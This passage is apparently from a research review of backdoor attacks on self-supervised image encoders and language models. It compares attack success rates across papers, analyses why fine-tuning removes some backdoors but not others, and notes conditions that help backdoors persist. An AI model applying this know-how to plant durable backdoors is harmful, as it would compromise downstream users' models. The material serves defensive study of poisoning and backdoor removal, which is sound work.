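| CTRL | About 10% (MoCo v2), 66% (BYOL), 93.2% (SimSiam), 97.9% (SimCLR) | Near chance |
| BLTO | 90.8–92.8% | About 10 points lower than on CIFAR-10 |
| Noisy Alignment | Above 88% with every method | About 85% (MoCo v2), close to 100% with the others |
| PoisonedEncoder | No better than chance | Not tested |
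| CorruptEncoder | About chance | Not tested |

A separate group got even higher success rates with Noisy Alignment than its developers had, which is the best evidence that the attack is strong. With SimCLR on ImageNet-100, for example, the ASR was close to 100%, compared with the developers' 64.8%. BLTO's ASR also stayed high, although it fluctuated considerably during training on ImageNet-100, and its figures need the clean-encoder correction here too. The framework didn't disadvantage older attacks in general, since CTRL did better with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 than in its original paper.

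Dai and colleagues' study has limits that affect all six attacks. It does not specify the classifier behind its success rates, so these may not strictly be linear-probing results. It also used a single target class for the CIFAR-10 comparison. Saha and colleagues' results ranged from no effect to more than 50% with the same pretraining method, which suggests that one target class is weak evidence. The ImageNet-100 encoders were also weak, with clean accuracies of about 32% to 51%, compared with 66% to 80% in the Noisy Alignment paper. Noisy Alignment still succeeded on the weaker encoders, so weakness alone cannot explain why other attacks failed.

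### Why the same attack gets different scores

Two combinations of attack, dataset and pretraining method appear in most of the papers. The first column below gives results for SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100 with BYOL, and the second gives results for CTRL on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR.

| Tested by | SSL-Backdoor | CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 29.1% | – |
| Li and colleagues | 7.6% | 85.3% |
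| Sun and colleagues | 13.9% | 32.2% |
| *Noisy Alignment* | 70.2% | 22.0% (81.1% without blur) |
| Dai and colleagues | Near 1% | 97.9% |

Patch size probably explains why SSL-Backdoor almost completely failed in Dai and colleagues' ImageNet-100 test. Saha and colleagues' patch is 50 pixels wide and covers about 5% of a 224 × 224 image. Dai and colleagues kept their patch the same size in pixels for both the small CIFAR-10 images and the much larger ImageNet-100 images. A patch 5 pixels wide, Li and colleagues' example size, would cover 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.05% of a 224 × 224 one. Dai and colleagues attribute the failure to the patch's small relative size and suggest scaling it to the image resolution. Their test therefore shows that a tiny patch fails, but it is not a fair test of SSL-Backdoor as Saha and colleagues used it.

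The Noisy Alignment paper also uses a 50-pixel patch and reports an ASR between 33.9% and 70.2% for SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100. A network trained with labels on the same poisoned images had an ASR of only 24.8%, so the self-supervised encoders were more vulnerable.

Patch size does not explain all the differences between results. With MoCo v2, the developers reported 50.9% for SSL-Backdoor, while Saha and colleagues averaged 9.3% with the same dataset, patch size and poisoning rate. Their best result for any single class with that method was 29.9%. The classifiers clearly differed, since clean accuracy was 67.9% for the developers and 50.1% for Saha and colleagues. One possible reason is that Saha and colleagues used only 1% of the labels for these results.

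Dai and colleagues attribute CTRL's low scores to the resolution of ImageNet-100, arguing that the fixed perturbation spreads too thinly over a larger image for the encoder to learn it. Blur is at least as plausible an explanation. Sun and colleagues measured ASRs between 35.6% and 46.6% for CTRL on ImageNet-100 without blur, while CTRL scored between 0.1% and 4.7% in the Noisy Alignment paper's tests, which included it. Blurring is a common augmentation, so an attack that fails under it has a serious practical weakness, and CTRL's low scores are not simply unfair.

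CTRL's failure with MoCo v2 may have the same cause, because blur is part of that method's standard augmentations. Removing blur on CIFAR-10 raised CTRL's ASR with MoCo v2 from 11.2% to 40.1% in the Noisy Alignment tests. That was still the lowest of the four methods, so something else about MoCo v2 probably also weakens CTRL. Dai and colleagues suggest that the cause is its slowly updated second encoder, but CTRL reached about 66% in their tests with BYOL, which also has one.

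Trigger strength could explain another discrepancy. Sun and colleagues used CTRL's original augmentations, without blur, but got an ASR of 32.2% on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR instead of 85.3%. Li and colleagues got a similar figure, 36%, when the trigger was no stronger at test time than in the poisoned images. If Sun and colleagues also did not strengthen the trigger for testing, the two results may agree fairly well.

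Dai and colleagues argue that PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder failed because both attacks need a target class that is absent from the pretraining data, so that the encoder learns about the class mainly from the poisoned images. CIFAR-10 contains thousands of clean images of trucks, the target class, which they say interfere with the association. An attacker who targets a common object could realistically face the same obstacle, since a large web collection will probably contain many clean pictures of it. But Dai and colleagues did not repeat the test with trucks removed from the pretraining set, so their explanation is untested. Clean target images also don't stop data poisoning in general, because Noisy Alignment worked with the same target class.

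The comparison is least fair to PoisonedEncoder, which targets only specific images and so would be expected to score low on arbitrary images with the trigger. CorruptEncoder targets any image with the trigger, and it usually succeeded in its inventors' tests. The Noisy Alignment paper tested an improved version, CorruptEncoder+, on ImageNet-100 using reference images from its inventors, and it scored between 20.4% and 55.1%. The attack's chance-level result with trucks is therefore better evidence that it depends on the setting than that it does not work.

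With the encoder frozen, attack success rates range from chance to nearly 100%, so the rate for a fine-tuned model is hard to interpret on its own. A rate of 20% after fine-tuning may be a drop from 90%, or it may never have been higher. Distinguishing the two requires testing the same poisoned encoder while it is frozen, with the same trigger and target class.

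## How much of the backdoor is left after the whole encoder is fine-tuned?

Published results range from nearly all of the backdoor surviving to nearly none. Two groups that poisoned CIFAR-10 found that most of the backdoor survived full fine-tuning, but one of them found that most of it disappeared on ImageNet-100. A tampered encoder lost nearly all of its backdoor after one pass through the downstream data. The groups also fine-tuned their models very differently, so the results are hard to interpret without the details of each experiment.

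Since the attacks start from different success rates, it helps to subtract chance, c, from the rates before and after full fine-tuning and compare what remains:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{full}} - c}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{frozen}} - c}$$

With ten classes, c is 10%, so an attack that falls from 90% to 50% retains half its effect.

### Poisoned encoders on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison for poisoned data. They pretrained encoders with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 images, some with CTRL's faint trigger. They then trained either the classifier alone or the full model on clean labeled images.

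| Trigger strength | ASR, head alone tuned | ASR, all weights tuned | Clean accuracy, head alone tuned | Clean accuracy, all weights tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67.3% | 65.1% | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| 100 | 86.3% | 71.7% | 81.1% | 84.5% |

The attack retained 96% of its effect at a test-time strength of 50 and 81% at 100. The researchers conclude that the tuning method has only a "modest impact", citing the gap of 2.2 percentage points at strength 50. They don't discuss the drop of 14.6 points at strength 100, which they used for their main results.

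Both gaps may be partly noise. Clean accuracy differs slightly between the two strengths, which changing only the trigger on the test images could not cause, so the rows must come from separate training runs and perhaps from different encoders. The paper also doesn't specify whether "strength" refers to the test images, the poisoned images or both. It probably refers to the test images, because the 86.3% at strength 100 nearly matches the paper's main result of 85.3%. But elsewhere the paper reports an ASR of 36% at a test-time strength of 50, compared with 67.3% here. If both experiments used the same settings, their results differ by 31 points, about twice the larger gap. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that most of the backdoor survived, but a poor basis for estimating how much was lost.

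The encoder may also have been tuned very little. The default settings for training a classifier were 50 labeled images per class, a batch size of 512 and 20 epochs. With ten classes, all 500 images fit into one batch, so 20 epochs mean only 20 weight updates. No separate settings are listed for fine-tuning the full model. If the same settings were used, the experiment shows that CTRL survives a brief adjustment of the encoder. A user with thousands of labeled images would normally make far more updates.

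The encoder did change, however. Full-model tuning raised clean accuracy by 3.4 to 3.8 points. The 500 labeled images came from the 10,000-image test set, so some of that gain could be memorization, but even perfect recall of all 500 would add only about one point. The default learning rate of 0.2 was also high enough for 20 updates to move the weights noticeably.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found evidence that light fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, they took a classifier that had learned a backdoor from labeled CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuned a copy slightly. They then trained a curve of intermediate models connecting the original and the copy. The loss on poisoned images stayed low along the curve, so these models still assigned triggered images to the target class. Because the classifier was trained with supervision,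 the result shows only that a small change to the weights may not remove a backdoor.

Wang and colleagues probably tuned their encoders for much longer, which makes their results better evidence that a backdoor planted through poisoned data can survive fine-tuning. They set aside 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 5,000 labeled images, and fully fine-tuned poisoned SimCLR encoders on it for 30 epochs. They don't give a batch size or learning rate for this step, but a batch size of 256 would mean about 600 updates.

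They tested their two methods for choosing images to poison without knowing the labels. One clusters the images with a standard algorithm and poisons images from a small cluster. The other, contrastive selection, selects a set of images that resemble one another and differ from the rest. For comparison, they tested a label-aware attack that puts the same trigger on images from a single known class.

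The clustering attack's success rate fell from 98.8% with a frozen encoder to 83.2% after full fine-tuning, and contrastive selection's fell from 88.2% to 70.4%. The label-aware attack's rate fell to 67.6% from either 95.3% or 99.6%, because Wang and colleagues tested it on two target classes and don't specify which one they used for fine-tuning. The three attacks retained about 82%, 77% and 64% to 67% of their effect, respectively.

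These losses are larger than CTRL's, but the attacks remained highly effective. With the clustering attack, the fine-tuned model correctly classified 88.2% of clean images but only 24.6% of triggered ones. Twenty updates may have been too few to test CTRL properly, but a short tuning run is probably not the only reason poisoned backdoors survive on CIFAR-10.

### Poisoned encoders on ImageNet-100

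The same three attacks did much worse on ImageNet-100. Wang and colleagues again used 10% of the training set, about 13,000 labeled images, and tuned for 15 epochs. The success rate fell from 74.5% to 24.6% for contrastive selection and from 40.3% to 4.2% for clustering. For the label-aware attack, it fell to 19.5% from either 53.5% or 75.0%. Measured above the 1% chance rate, contrastive selection retained about 32% of its effect, clustering 8%, and the label-aware attack 25% to 35%.

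A rate of 24.6% is still serious, since the trigger would send about a quarter of all images from other classes to one class. The clustering attack's remaining 4.2% matters much less. That model correctly classified 58.0% of triggered images and 64.1% of clean ones, and part of this roughly six-point gap is probably due to the patch covering part of the picture rather than to the backdoor. When the researchers poisoned randomly chosen images, which produced no working backdoor, the patch still lowered accuracy by 3.4 points with a frozen SimCLR encoder.

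The amount of tuning does not obviously explain the difference between the datasets. Thirty epochs on 5,000 images is 150,000 training examples, counting repeats, and 15 epochs on 13,000 images is 195,000. The poisoning rate was 6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on ImageNet-100, but ImageNet-100 has ten times as many classes, so each rate corresponds to about 60% of one class. Without the learning rates, we can't rule out that they differed.

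The other ImageNet-100 result comes from Saha and colleagues, who trained a masked autoencoder with 0.5% of the images poisoned, as in their main SSL-Backdoor experiment. A linear head trained on 1% of the labels performed poorly on this kind of encoder, so they fine-tuned the whole network on that 1% instead, about 13 images per class.

On average, the model wrongly assigned 13 of 4,950 triggered non-target images (0.3%) to the target class with a clean encoder and 82 (1.7%) with a poisoned one. With frozen view-based encoders, the same poisoning rate and number of labels had produced average rates of 9.3% to 29.1%. Some of the backdoor remained, though. When the target class was "gas mask", the poisoned model wrongly assigned 291 triggered images (5.9%) to that class, compared with 52 for the clean model.

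Saha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the weak result. Masked autoencoders do not match two views of an image, so the trigger may never have become closely linked to the target class. Alternatively, pretraining may have created that link and full fine-tuning may have removed it. The experiment changed the pretraining method and the tuning method together, so it cannot separate the two explanations. It also changed the architecture, from a ResNet-18 to the larger ViT-B, a vision transformer.

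The attack's failure on frozen Jigsaw and RotNet encoders supports the first explanation, but those encoders were too inaccurate for the evidence to be conclusive. The fine-tuned masked autoencoder was about 64% accurate on clean images, so its result is harder to attribute to a poor model.

The result shows that this combination of pretraining and tuning is fairly resistant to SSL-Backdoor, but it does not compare the same encoder before and after fine-tuning. To make that comparison, the researchers could have fully fine-tuned the poisoned MoCo v2 encoders, whose frozen results they already had, or frozen the masked autoencoder and trained its head on more labels. They repeated the linear evaluation with 10% of the labels for the other five methods, but not for the masked autoencoder.

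Their tuning recipe also used a layer decay of 0.65, which means that each layer's learning rate was 65% of that of the layer above. In a network with 12 blocks, the first block's rate is less than 1% of the head's, so the earliest layers probably changed very little, even though all the weights were free to change.

### A tampered encoder

In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) reached a much more optimistic conclusion than the results on poisoned CIFAR-10 encoders suggest. They tested the tampering attack BadEncoder on ResNet-18 encoders pretrained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, another ten-class photo dataset. The downstream tasks were CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN.

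For each task they trained either the head alone or the whole model, with the same learning rate of 0.0003 and for up to 200 epochs. The comparison is cleaner than most because the main difference between the two procedures was whether the encoder's weights could change. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 as the downstream task, the attack success rate was 99.8% when the encoder was frozen. One epoch of full fine-tuning, which took roughly 14 seconds on one graphics processor, reduced it to 12.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Measured above chance, BadEncoder retained about 3% of its effect.

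One epoch may also be only 20 updates. This assumes that STL-10 has its standard 5,000 labeled training images, although Sha and colleagues list 50,000, and that the batch size is 256, which they specify for pretraining but not for the downstream step. The CTRL experiment may have used the same number of updates, and most of its backdoor remained. If both calculations are right, the number of updates alone cannot explain why CTRL survived and BadEncoder didn't.

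In the opposite direction, from STL-10 to CIFAR-10, the ASR was already 0.2% with the encoder frozen. Sha and colleagues comment that BadEncoder is not stable across datasets. Fine-tuning had no backdoor to remove in this case, so a low ASR afterwards would not be evidence that it works. Their claim that full fine-tuning always removes the injected backdoor immediately should rest only on the cases in which the attack succeeded with the encoder frozen.

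The result still matters for users because many of them would fine-tune the whole encoder anyway to get better accuracy. Sha and colleagues therefore describe the removal as free. Jin and colleagues found that full fine-tuning often defeated older tampering attacks too. But BadEncoder's designers assumed a frozen encoder, so its failure under full fine-tuning is weak evidence about other attacks.

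### The effect of the learning rate

Sha and colleagues found much more persistent backdoors in networks trained with labels. In one set of experiments, they planted backdoors in CIFAR-100 classifiers, replaced the final layer and fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10 or on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. BadNets, the best known of the five attacks they tried, adds a visible patch to some training images and gives those images the target label.

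On CIFAR-10, the ASR for BadNets started at 94.5% and fell to 37.8% after one epoch of fine-tuning and about 20% after 20 epochs. It was still 22.1% after 100. The starting rate seems to be for the original classifier. The paper reports no version in which only the new final layer was trained, so it is unclear how much of the initial drop came from changing the encoder and how much from replacing the old classes.

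The measure is also looser here than in the other experiments. CIFAR-10 lacks the original target class, so the attacker can only hope that triggered images end up together in some class and can't choose which. A rate of about 20% in a ten-class task therefore means that only a modest part of the backdoor is left.

The researchers removed that remnant with super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again for the first ten epochs, then continues with a maximum of 0.001. The high rates are meant to make the network forget the trigger, and the low rates are meant to preserve its accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 task, the ASR of BadNets fell to 9.6% within three epochs.

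They studied the learning rate more closely in stand-alone classifiers, which a user could download and deploy without further training. They fine-tuned each network on a clean version of its original training data. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the ASR remained high even after 100 epochs. At 0.001, the backdoor gradually faded over 100 epochs, and at 0.1 it disappeared within one, although clean accuracy also fell.

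Even that pattern depends on the attack. Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, still had an ASR of 97.8% on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, apparently at a learning rate of 0.001. With 50,000 training images and a batch size of 256, this is nearly 20,000 updates. Super-fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 8.1%. A backdoor can therefore survive a long tuning run if the learning rate is low, so a test that reports the number of epochs also needs to report the learning rate.

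These thresholds may not apply to self-supervised encoders, because the stand-alone networks had learned the trigger together with a false label and kept their original final layer. Sha and colleagues did not vary the learning rate for BadEncoder because they regarded fine-tuning as a step the user would take anyway.

Learning rates are also not comparable between optimizers. The supervised experiments used SGD, which makes each weight update proportional to the gradient. The encoder experiments apparently used Adam, which rescales each update so that a weight typically moves by about the learning rate, even if its gradient is small. A learning rate of 0.0003 can therefore change a network much faster with Adam than with SGD.

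### The comparisons side by side

The table gives the ASR with a frozen encoder and after full fine-tuning, except where noted. A single dataset name means pretraining and the downstream task used the same dataset.

| Attack | Data | Labeled images | Tuning | Learning rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Poisoned pretraining data** | | | | | | |
| CTRL, strength 50 | CIFAR-10 | 500 by default | About 20 updates by default | 0.2 by default | 67.3% | 65.1% |
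| CTRL, strength 100 | CIFAR-10 | 500 by default | About 20 updates by default | 0.2 by default | 86.3% | 71.7% |
| No-label, clustering | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 30 epochs | Not given | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| No-label, contrastive | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 30 epochs | Not given | 88.2% | 70.4% |
| Label-aware | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 30 epochs | Not given | 95.3% or 99.6% | 67.6% |
| No-label, clustering | ImageNet-100 | About 13,000 | 15 epochs | Not given | 40.3% | 4.2% |
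| No-label, contrastive | ImageNet-100 | About 13,000 | 15 epochs | Not given | 74.5% | 24.6% |
| Label-aware | ImageNet-100 | About 13,000 | 15 epochs | Not given | 53.5% or 75.0% | 19.5% |
| SSL-Backdoor, masked autoencoder | ImageNet-100 | About 1,300 | 100 epochs | 0.0005, lower in early layers | No frozen result | 1.7% (clean encoder 0.3%) |
| **Tampered encoder** | | | | | | |
| BadEncoder | CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 5,000 | 1 epoch, about 20 updates | 0.0003 | 99.8% | 12.7% |
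| BadEncoder | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Up to 200 epochs | 0.0003 | 0.2% | No backdoor to remove |
| **Supervised network** | | | | | | |
| BadNets | CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 100 epochs, about 20,000 updates | 0.001 | 94.5% (original classifier) | 22.1% |
| Blended | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 100 epochs, about 20,000 updates | 0.001 | 99.8% (original classifier) | 97.8% |

Nine of the thirteen rows concern poisoned pretraining data, but they come from only three papers. Eight of those nine have results both before and after full fine-tuning, and these come from two papers. All eight use SimCLR encoders and take the downstream images from the same dataset as the pretraining images. None covers MoCo v2, BYOL or SimSiam, even though the success of an attack on a frozen encoder depends heavily on the pretraining method.

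*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* doesn't report whether its attack, the strongest of the poisoning attacks against frozen encoders, survives fine-tuning of the whole encoder. Its results for Noisy Alignment, and its retests of SSL-Backdoor, CTRL, BLTO and CorruptEncoder+, use a linear head on a frozen encoder. The paper also lists an ASR of 100% for "finetune" with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. But in that experiment, fine-tuning on poisoned image-caption pairs plants the backdoor, so the figure doesn't measure whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data.

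The table also compares only the two extremes, training the head alone and training every weight. A user might instead tune just the last few blocks, or use low-rank adapters, which add small trainable matrices to layers whose original weights stay fixed. The results would plausibly fall in between, but these experiments don't confirm it.

Another weakness is that neither Li and colleagues' comparison nor Wang and colleagues' includes a clean encoder that went through the same full fine-tuning. This hardly matters for rates of 65% to 83%, because without a backdoor, a patch or faint pattern would not send most images to one class. It matters more for the 4.2% on ImageNet-100. The masked-autoencoder experiment does have such a control, which is the only reason a rate as low as 1.7% can be recognized as a small effect of the poisoning.

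The results so far suggest that poisoned backdoors last longer than tampered ones, even though tampering is the stronger attack. BadEncoder's attack success was near chance after one epoch of fine-tuning, while the backdoors in the poisoned CIFAR-10 encoders still mostly worked. But BadEncoder's backdoor also had to carry over to a new dataset, and its fine-tuning used a different learning rate and probably a different optimizer. None of these papers compares a poisoned encoder with a tampered one under the same fine-tuning setup.

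## Why does fine-tuning weaken some backdoors and not others?

Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't directly train a model to ignore a backdoor's trigger. None of the labeled images contains the trigger, so the model never makes a triggered mistake for the weight updates to correct. Yet BadEncoder's backdoor was almost gone after one epoch, while most of CTRL's remained.

Research on classifiers trained with labels has mostly tried to explain why backdoors persist. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) attributes this to neurons that respond to the trigger but stay nearly silent on clean images, so their gradients are close to zero and clean training barely changes them. *BAN* (2024) gives much the same reason. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned backdoored classifiers on all the available clean images, to rule out a shortage of data. The models still had a low loss on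 triggered images, which means the backdoor survived. Moving the weights further from their starting values did weaken it.

Silent neurons can explain why a backdoor survives fine-tuning, but explaining why one disappears requires working out how training on one image changes the model's response to another.

### How a step on a clean image affects a triggered one

Take a classifier with only two classes, "teapot" and "Rottweiler", and let m(x) be the Rottweiler score of image x minus its teapot score. The backdoor works on a triggered teapot x\* as long as m(x\*) is positive. A training step on a clean image x, with loss ℓ and learning rate η, changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(x). If the step is small, its effect on the triggered teapot is approximately

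$$\Delta m(x_*) \approx -\eta\,\nabla \ell(x)\cdot\nabla m(x_*)$$

The gradient ∇m(x\*) lists how strongly each weight affects the triggered teapot's margin. With cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, ∇ℓ(x) is a multiple of ∇m(x), and the formula becomes

$$\Delta m(x_*) \approx \begin{cases} -\eta\,p_{\text{Rott}}(x)\;\nabla m(x)\cdot\nabla m(x_*) & \text{if } x \text{ is a clean teapot}\\ +\eta\,p_{\text{teapot}}(x)\;\nabla m(x)\cdot\nabla m(x_*) & \text{if } x \text{ is a clean Rottweiler}\end{cases}$$

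Here p is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class, so it measures the error on the clean image. The dot product, or gradient overlap, is large and positive when the same weights affect both margins in the same direction, and zero when the gradients are perpendicular.

Suppose the triggered teapot's margin is 2, the learning rate is 0.01, the error is 0.5 and the overlap is 10. Each step on a clean teapot then lowers the margin by 0.05, so 40 such steps would erase it if nothing else changed. A step on a clean Rottweiler with the same error and overlap would add 0.05 back. With zero overlap, neither step would change the margin.

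Clean training can therefore erase a backdoor as a side effect. A teapot image with the trigger added still mostly shows a teapot. If the encoder represents that content, learning to recognize clean teapots also lowers the margin by which the classifier labels the triggered image a Rottweiler. But if the encoder represents the triggered image much like a Rottweiler, its gradient may overlap more with the gradients of clean Rottweiler images. Learning to recognize Rottweilers better would then help preserve the backdoor.

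Fine-tuning also changes a model's weights less when its errors are small. If the model already classifies the clean images correctly and confidently, its weights barely move. This may partly explain why low learning rates left backdoors in place when Sha and colleagues tuned stand-alone classifiers on clean versions of their original training data. A new task with an untrained head produces much larger errors.

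All of this holds only for small steps. At a high learning rate or over a long run, the gradients change, so the overlap at the start may not predict the outcome.

### Evidence about gradient overlap

If the trigger and the ordinary features depend on the same weights, it is harder to change one without disturbing the other. In supervised backdoors, this overlap seems to be small. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work identifying nearly perpendicular gradients for the backdoor and the ordinary task as a key characteristic of these attacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that existing defenses are especially weak against attacks without this property.

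Self-supervised backdoors probably belong to this harder group. Li and colleagues (2023) removed neurons from backdoored models, starting with those least active on clean images. In a classifier trained with labels, removing about 240 neurons brought the ASR to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In self-supervised encoders, the ASR and clean accuracy fell together, and stopping the attack required removing almost all the neurons in the layer. The explanation based on silent neurons therefore doesn't fit these encoders well.

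Backdoors also form differently in supervised and self-supervised training. In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images usually dropped much faster than on clean ones, as if the network were learning the trigger as a separate and easier task. In self-supervised training, the two losses fell at a similar pace.

When a backdoor shares neurons with ordinary features, clean fine-tuning could either weaken it or help preserve it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) used gradient alignment to optimize a trigger for SST-2, a task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. After full-model fine-tuning on programming and math problems, the ASR was 67%. With clean SST-2 examples mixed into the tuning data, SST-2 accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, and the ASR was 100%. Clean examples of the attacked task evidently helped keep the backdoor working.

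Something similar may have happened with the poisoned CIFAR-10 encoders, because the downstream data included many clean images of the target class. The ImageNet-100 backdoors lost most of their effect even though their downstream data also included the target class. But only about one image in a hundred belonged to that class, compared with one in ten on CIFAR-10, so far fewer training steps would have supported the trigger. This explanation is speculative. There seem to be no published measurements of gradient overlap in a poisoned self-supervised encoder, although it would be easy to compute for an encoder with a known trigger.

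### Weakened and erased backdoors

In the earlier linear example, fine-tuning can make the attack fail by removing only part of the backdoor. The classifier labels a triggered teapot "Rottweiler" when αρ exceeds 1 − α, where α is the trigger's share of the feature vector and ρ is its similarity to the Rottweiler direction. With α = 0.65, suppose fine-tuning lowers ρ from 0.8 to 0.4. The Rottweiler score then falls from 0.52 to 0.26, below the teapot score of 0.35, so the attack fails.

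The link between the trigger and the target class is still there, however. Rearranging the condition gives the smallest trigger share that works:

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

The threshold for α is about 0.56 when ρ is 0.8 and 0.71 when ρ is 0.4. In the second case, an attacker who can strengthen the trigger at test time until α reaches 0.75 gets a Rottweiler score of 0.30 against 0.25 for "teapot", so the attack works again. The attack fails at every trigger strength only when ρ is zero or below.

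A low attack success rate (ASR) at one trigger strength cannot show whether a backdoor has been weakened or erased. Testing several strengths, with a clean encoder as a control, could show which.

Fine-tuning can also stop the attack by lowering α. If the encoder becomes more responsive to the teapot and α drops to 0.5, the scores are 0.40 for "Rottweiler" and 0.50 for "teapot", even though ρ is still 0.8. The ASR would look the same in both cases.

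### What happens to features the clean data doesn't cover

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied how fine-tuning on one kind of image affects the features of other kinds. They worked with clean encoders, but their theory bears directly on triggers. In their simplified model, the encoder is a matrix B that turns an image x into the feature vector Bx, and the head is a vector v, so the output is v·Bx. With a squared loss and a prediction error e (the correct value minus the output), one step on x changes the encoder by 2ηe·vxᵀ. The feature vector of a trigger pattern r then changes by

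$$\Delta(Br) = 2\eta\,e\,(x\cdot r)\,v$$

If the trigger's pixels are perpendicular to every training image, x·r is always zero and fine-tuning never changes the trigger's feature vector. But fine-tuning does change the features of real Rottweilers, and the head changes along with them. The backdoor could therefore weaken because the target class's features have moved away from the trigger's.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, and that larger learning rates speed this up. A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, which training approaches from any starting point. Large neural networks don't satisfy this condition. They usually have more weights than the clean data can determine, as Kumar and colleagues' model does, so fine-tuning can leave traces of pretraining in directions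 the data doesn't cover.

In real networks, though, fine-tuning also changes the features of images outside the tuning data. Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved feature vectors on Living-17, an animal dataset in which the training and test images can show different subtypes, such as black bears and brown bears. The average distance was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for the others, about 11% less. The linear model's prediction of no movement is therefore clearly too strong for ordinary images, although a trigger's features might move less, because a colored square has far less in common with a black bear than a brown bear does.

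### Training the head first

The head's starting weights also matter because, in the formula, the encoder's update is proportional to the prediction error e. A new head usually starts with random weights, so its early predictions are mostly wrong, and these errors change the encoder substantially before the head has learned anything useful.

Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the head alone first and then tuning the whole model. On Living-17, this moved the features by 0.0011 for images like the training data and 0.0009 for the others, about one-seventeenth and one-nineteenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy averaged 85.7% on familiar kinds of images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 85.1% and 59.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

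If fine-tuning barely changes a poisoned encoder's features, it probably also leaves triggered images close to the target class. Full fine-tuning after linear probing might then preserve much more of the backdoor than full fine-tuning from a random head, even though both update every weight. A user who trained the head first to get better accuracy would have no reason to suspect this.

This is a prediction that no published work seems to have tested on a poisoned encoder. A good test would fine-tune two copies of the same encoder, one with a random head and one with a trained head, using the same learning rate and number of updates, and compare both with a frozen copy. Papers on backdoor removal should report how the head was initialized, because it could affect the result as much as the number of epochs.

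Other experiments suggest that how much fine-tuning changes a model does matter. In *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), researchers planted backdoors in different parts of models that control robots. Backdoors planted only in the parts that fine-tuning changes most had an average ASR of just 10.8% after tuning. In their tampering experiments, Jin and colleagues found CLIP harder to backdoor than a ResNet-50 and suggest that CLIP's features shift more during clean tuning.

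### Testing feature shifts on backdoored classifiers

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of the effect of the head's starting point in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They planted backdoors in ResNet-18 classifiers by poisoning 0.5% or 1% of the labeled CIFAR-10 training images, then tried to remove the backdoors with clean data. The table gives averages over four attacks and both poisoning rates.

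| Procedure | Head at the start | Weights that change | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | Original | None | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Linear probing | Original | Head | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Original | All | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Fine-tuning with a new head | Random | All | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| Encoder-only tuning | Random, then fixed | Encoder | 15.1% | 91.8% |

Starting fine-tuning from a random head removed more of the backdoor than starting from the original head, as the distortion theory predicts. The effect was strongest when only the encoder was tuned, because it had to rearrange its features to suit the fixed random head. This agrees with plots of the feature vectors for one attack, where triggered images separated clearly from the target class after encoder-only tuning but remained mixed with it after either kind of full fine-tuning.

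The comparison doesn't settle the question for self-supervised encoders. The original head learned from poisoned labels, so it could itself connect the trigger to the target class. A linear probe on a poisoned encoder learns only from clean data, so keeping it might preserve less of the backdoor.

The benefit of a new head also varied greatly, so a random head doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor. For BadNets, full fine-tuning with a random head left an attack success rate (ASR) of 16.7% at a poisoning rate of 1% but 79.3% at 0.5%. On the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, the same procedure left an average ASR of 67.0%, and encoder-only tuning left 43.9%. With a pretrained Swin Transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, the two procedures reduced the average ASR to 1.9% and 0.01%, respectively.

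Min and colleagues link the failures of fine-tuning to entanglement, meaning that the features of triggered images overlap with those of the target class. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed a separate cluster, and retraining the head was enough to assign them to other classes. At 1%, they overlapped with the target class, and neither linear probing nor ordinary fine-tuning reliably removed the backdoor. Self-supervised attacks are designed to create this kind of overlap.

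Their own method, Feature Shift Tuning, pushes the features to change while still training the head. It starts with a random head w, tunes all the weights and adds a penalty for resembling the original head:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta,w) + \lambda\,\langle w, w_{\text{orig}}\rangle, \qquad \|w\| = \|w_{\text{orig}}\|$$

θ stands for the encoder's weights, 𝓛 is the usual loss on clean images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fixing the head's length prevents the penalty from growing without limit. In a larger CIFAR-10 comparison with seven attacks, this method lowered the average ASR to 0.5%, with a clean accuracy of 93.1%.

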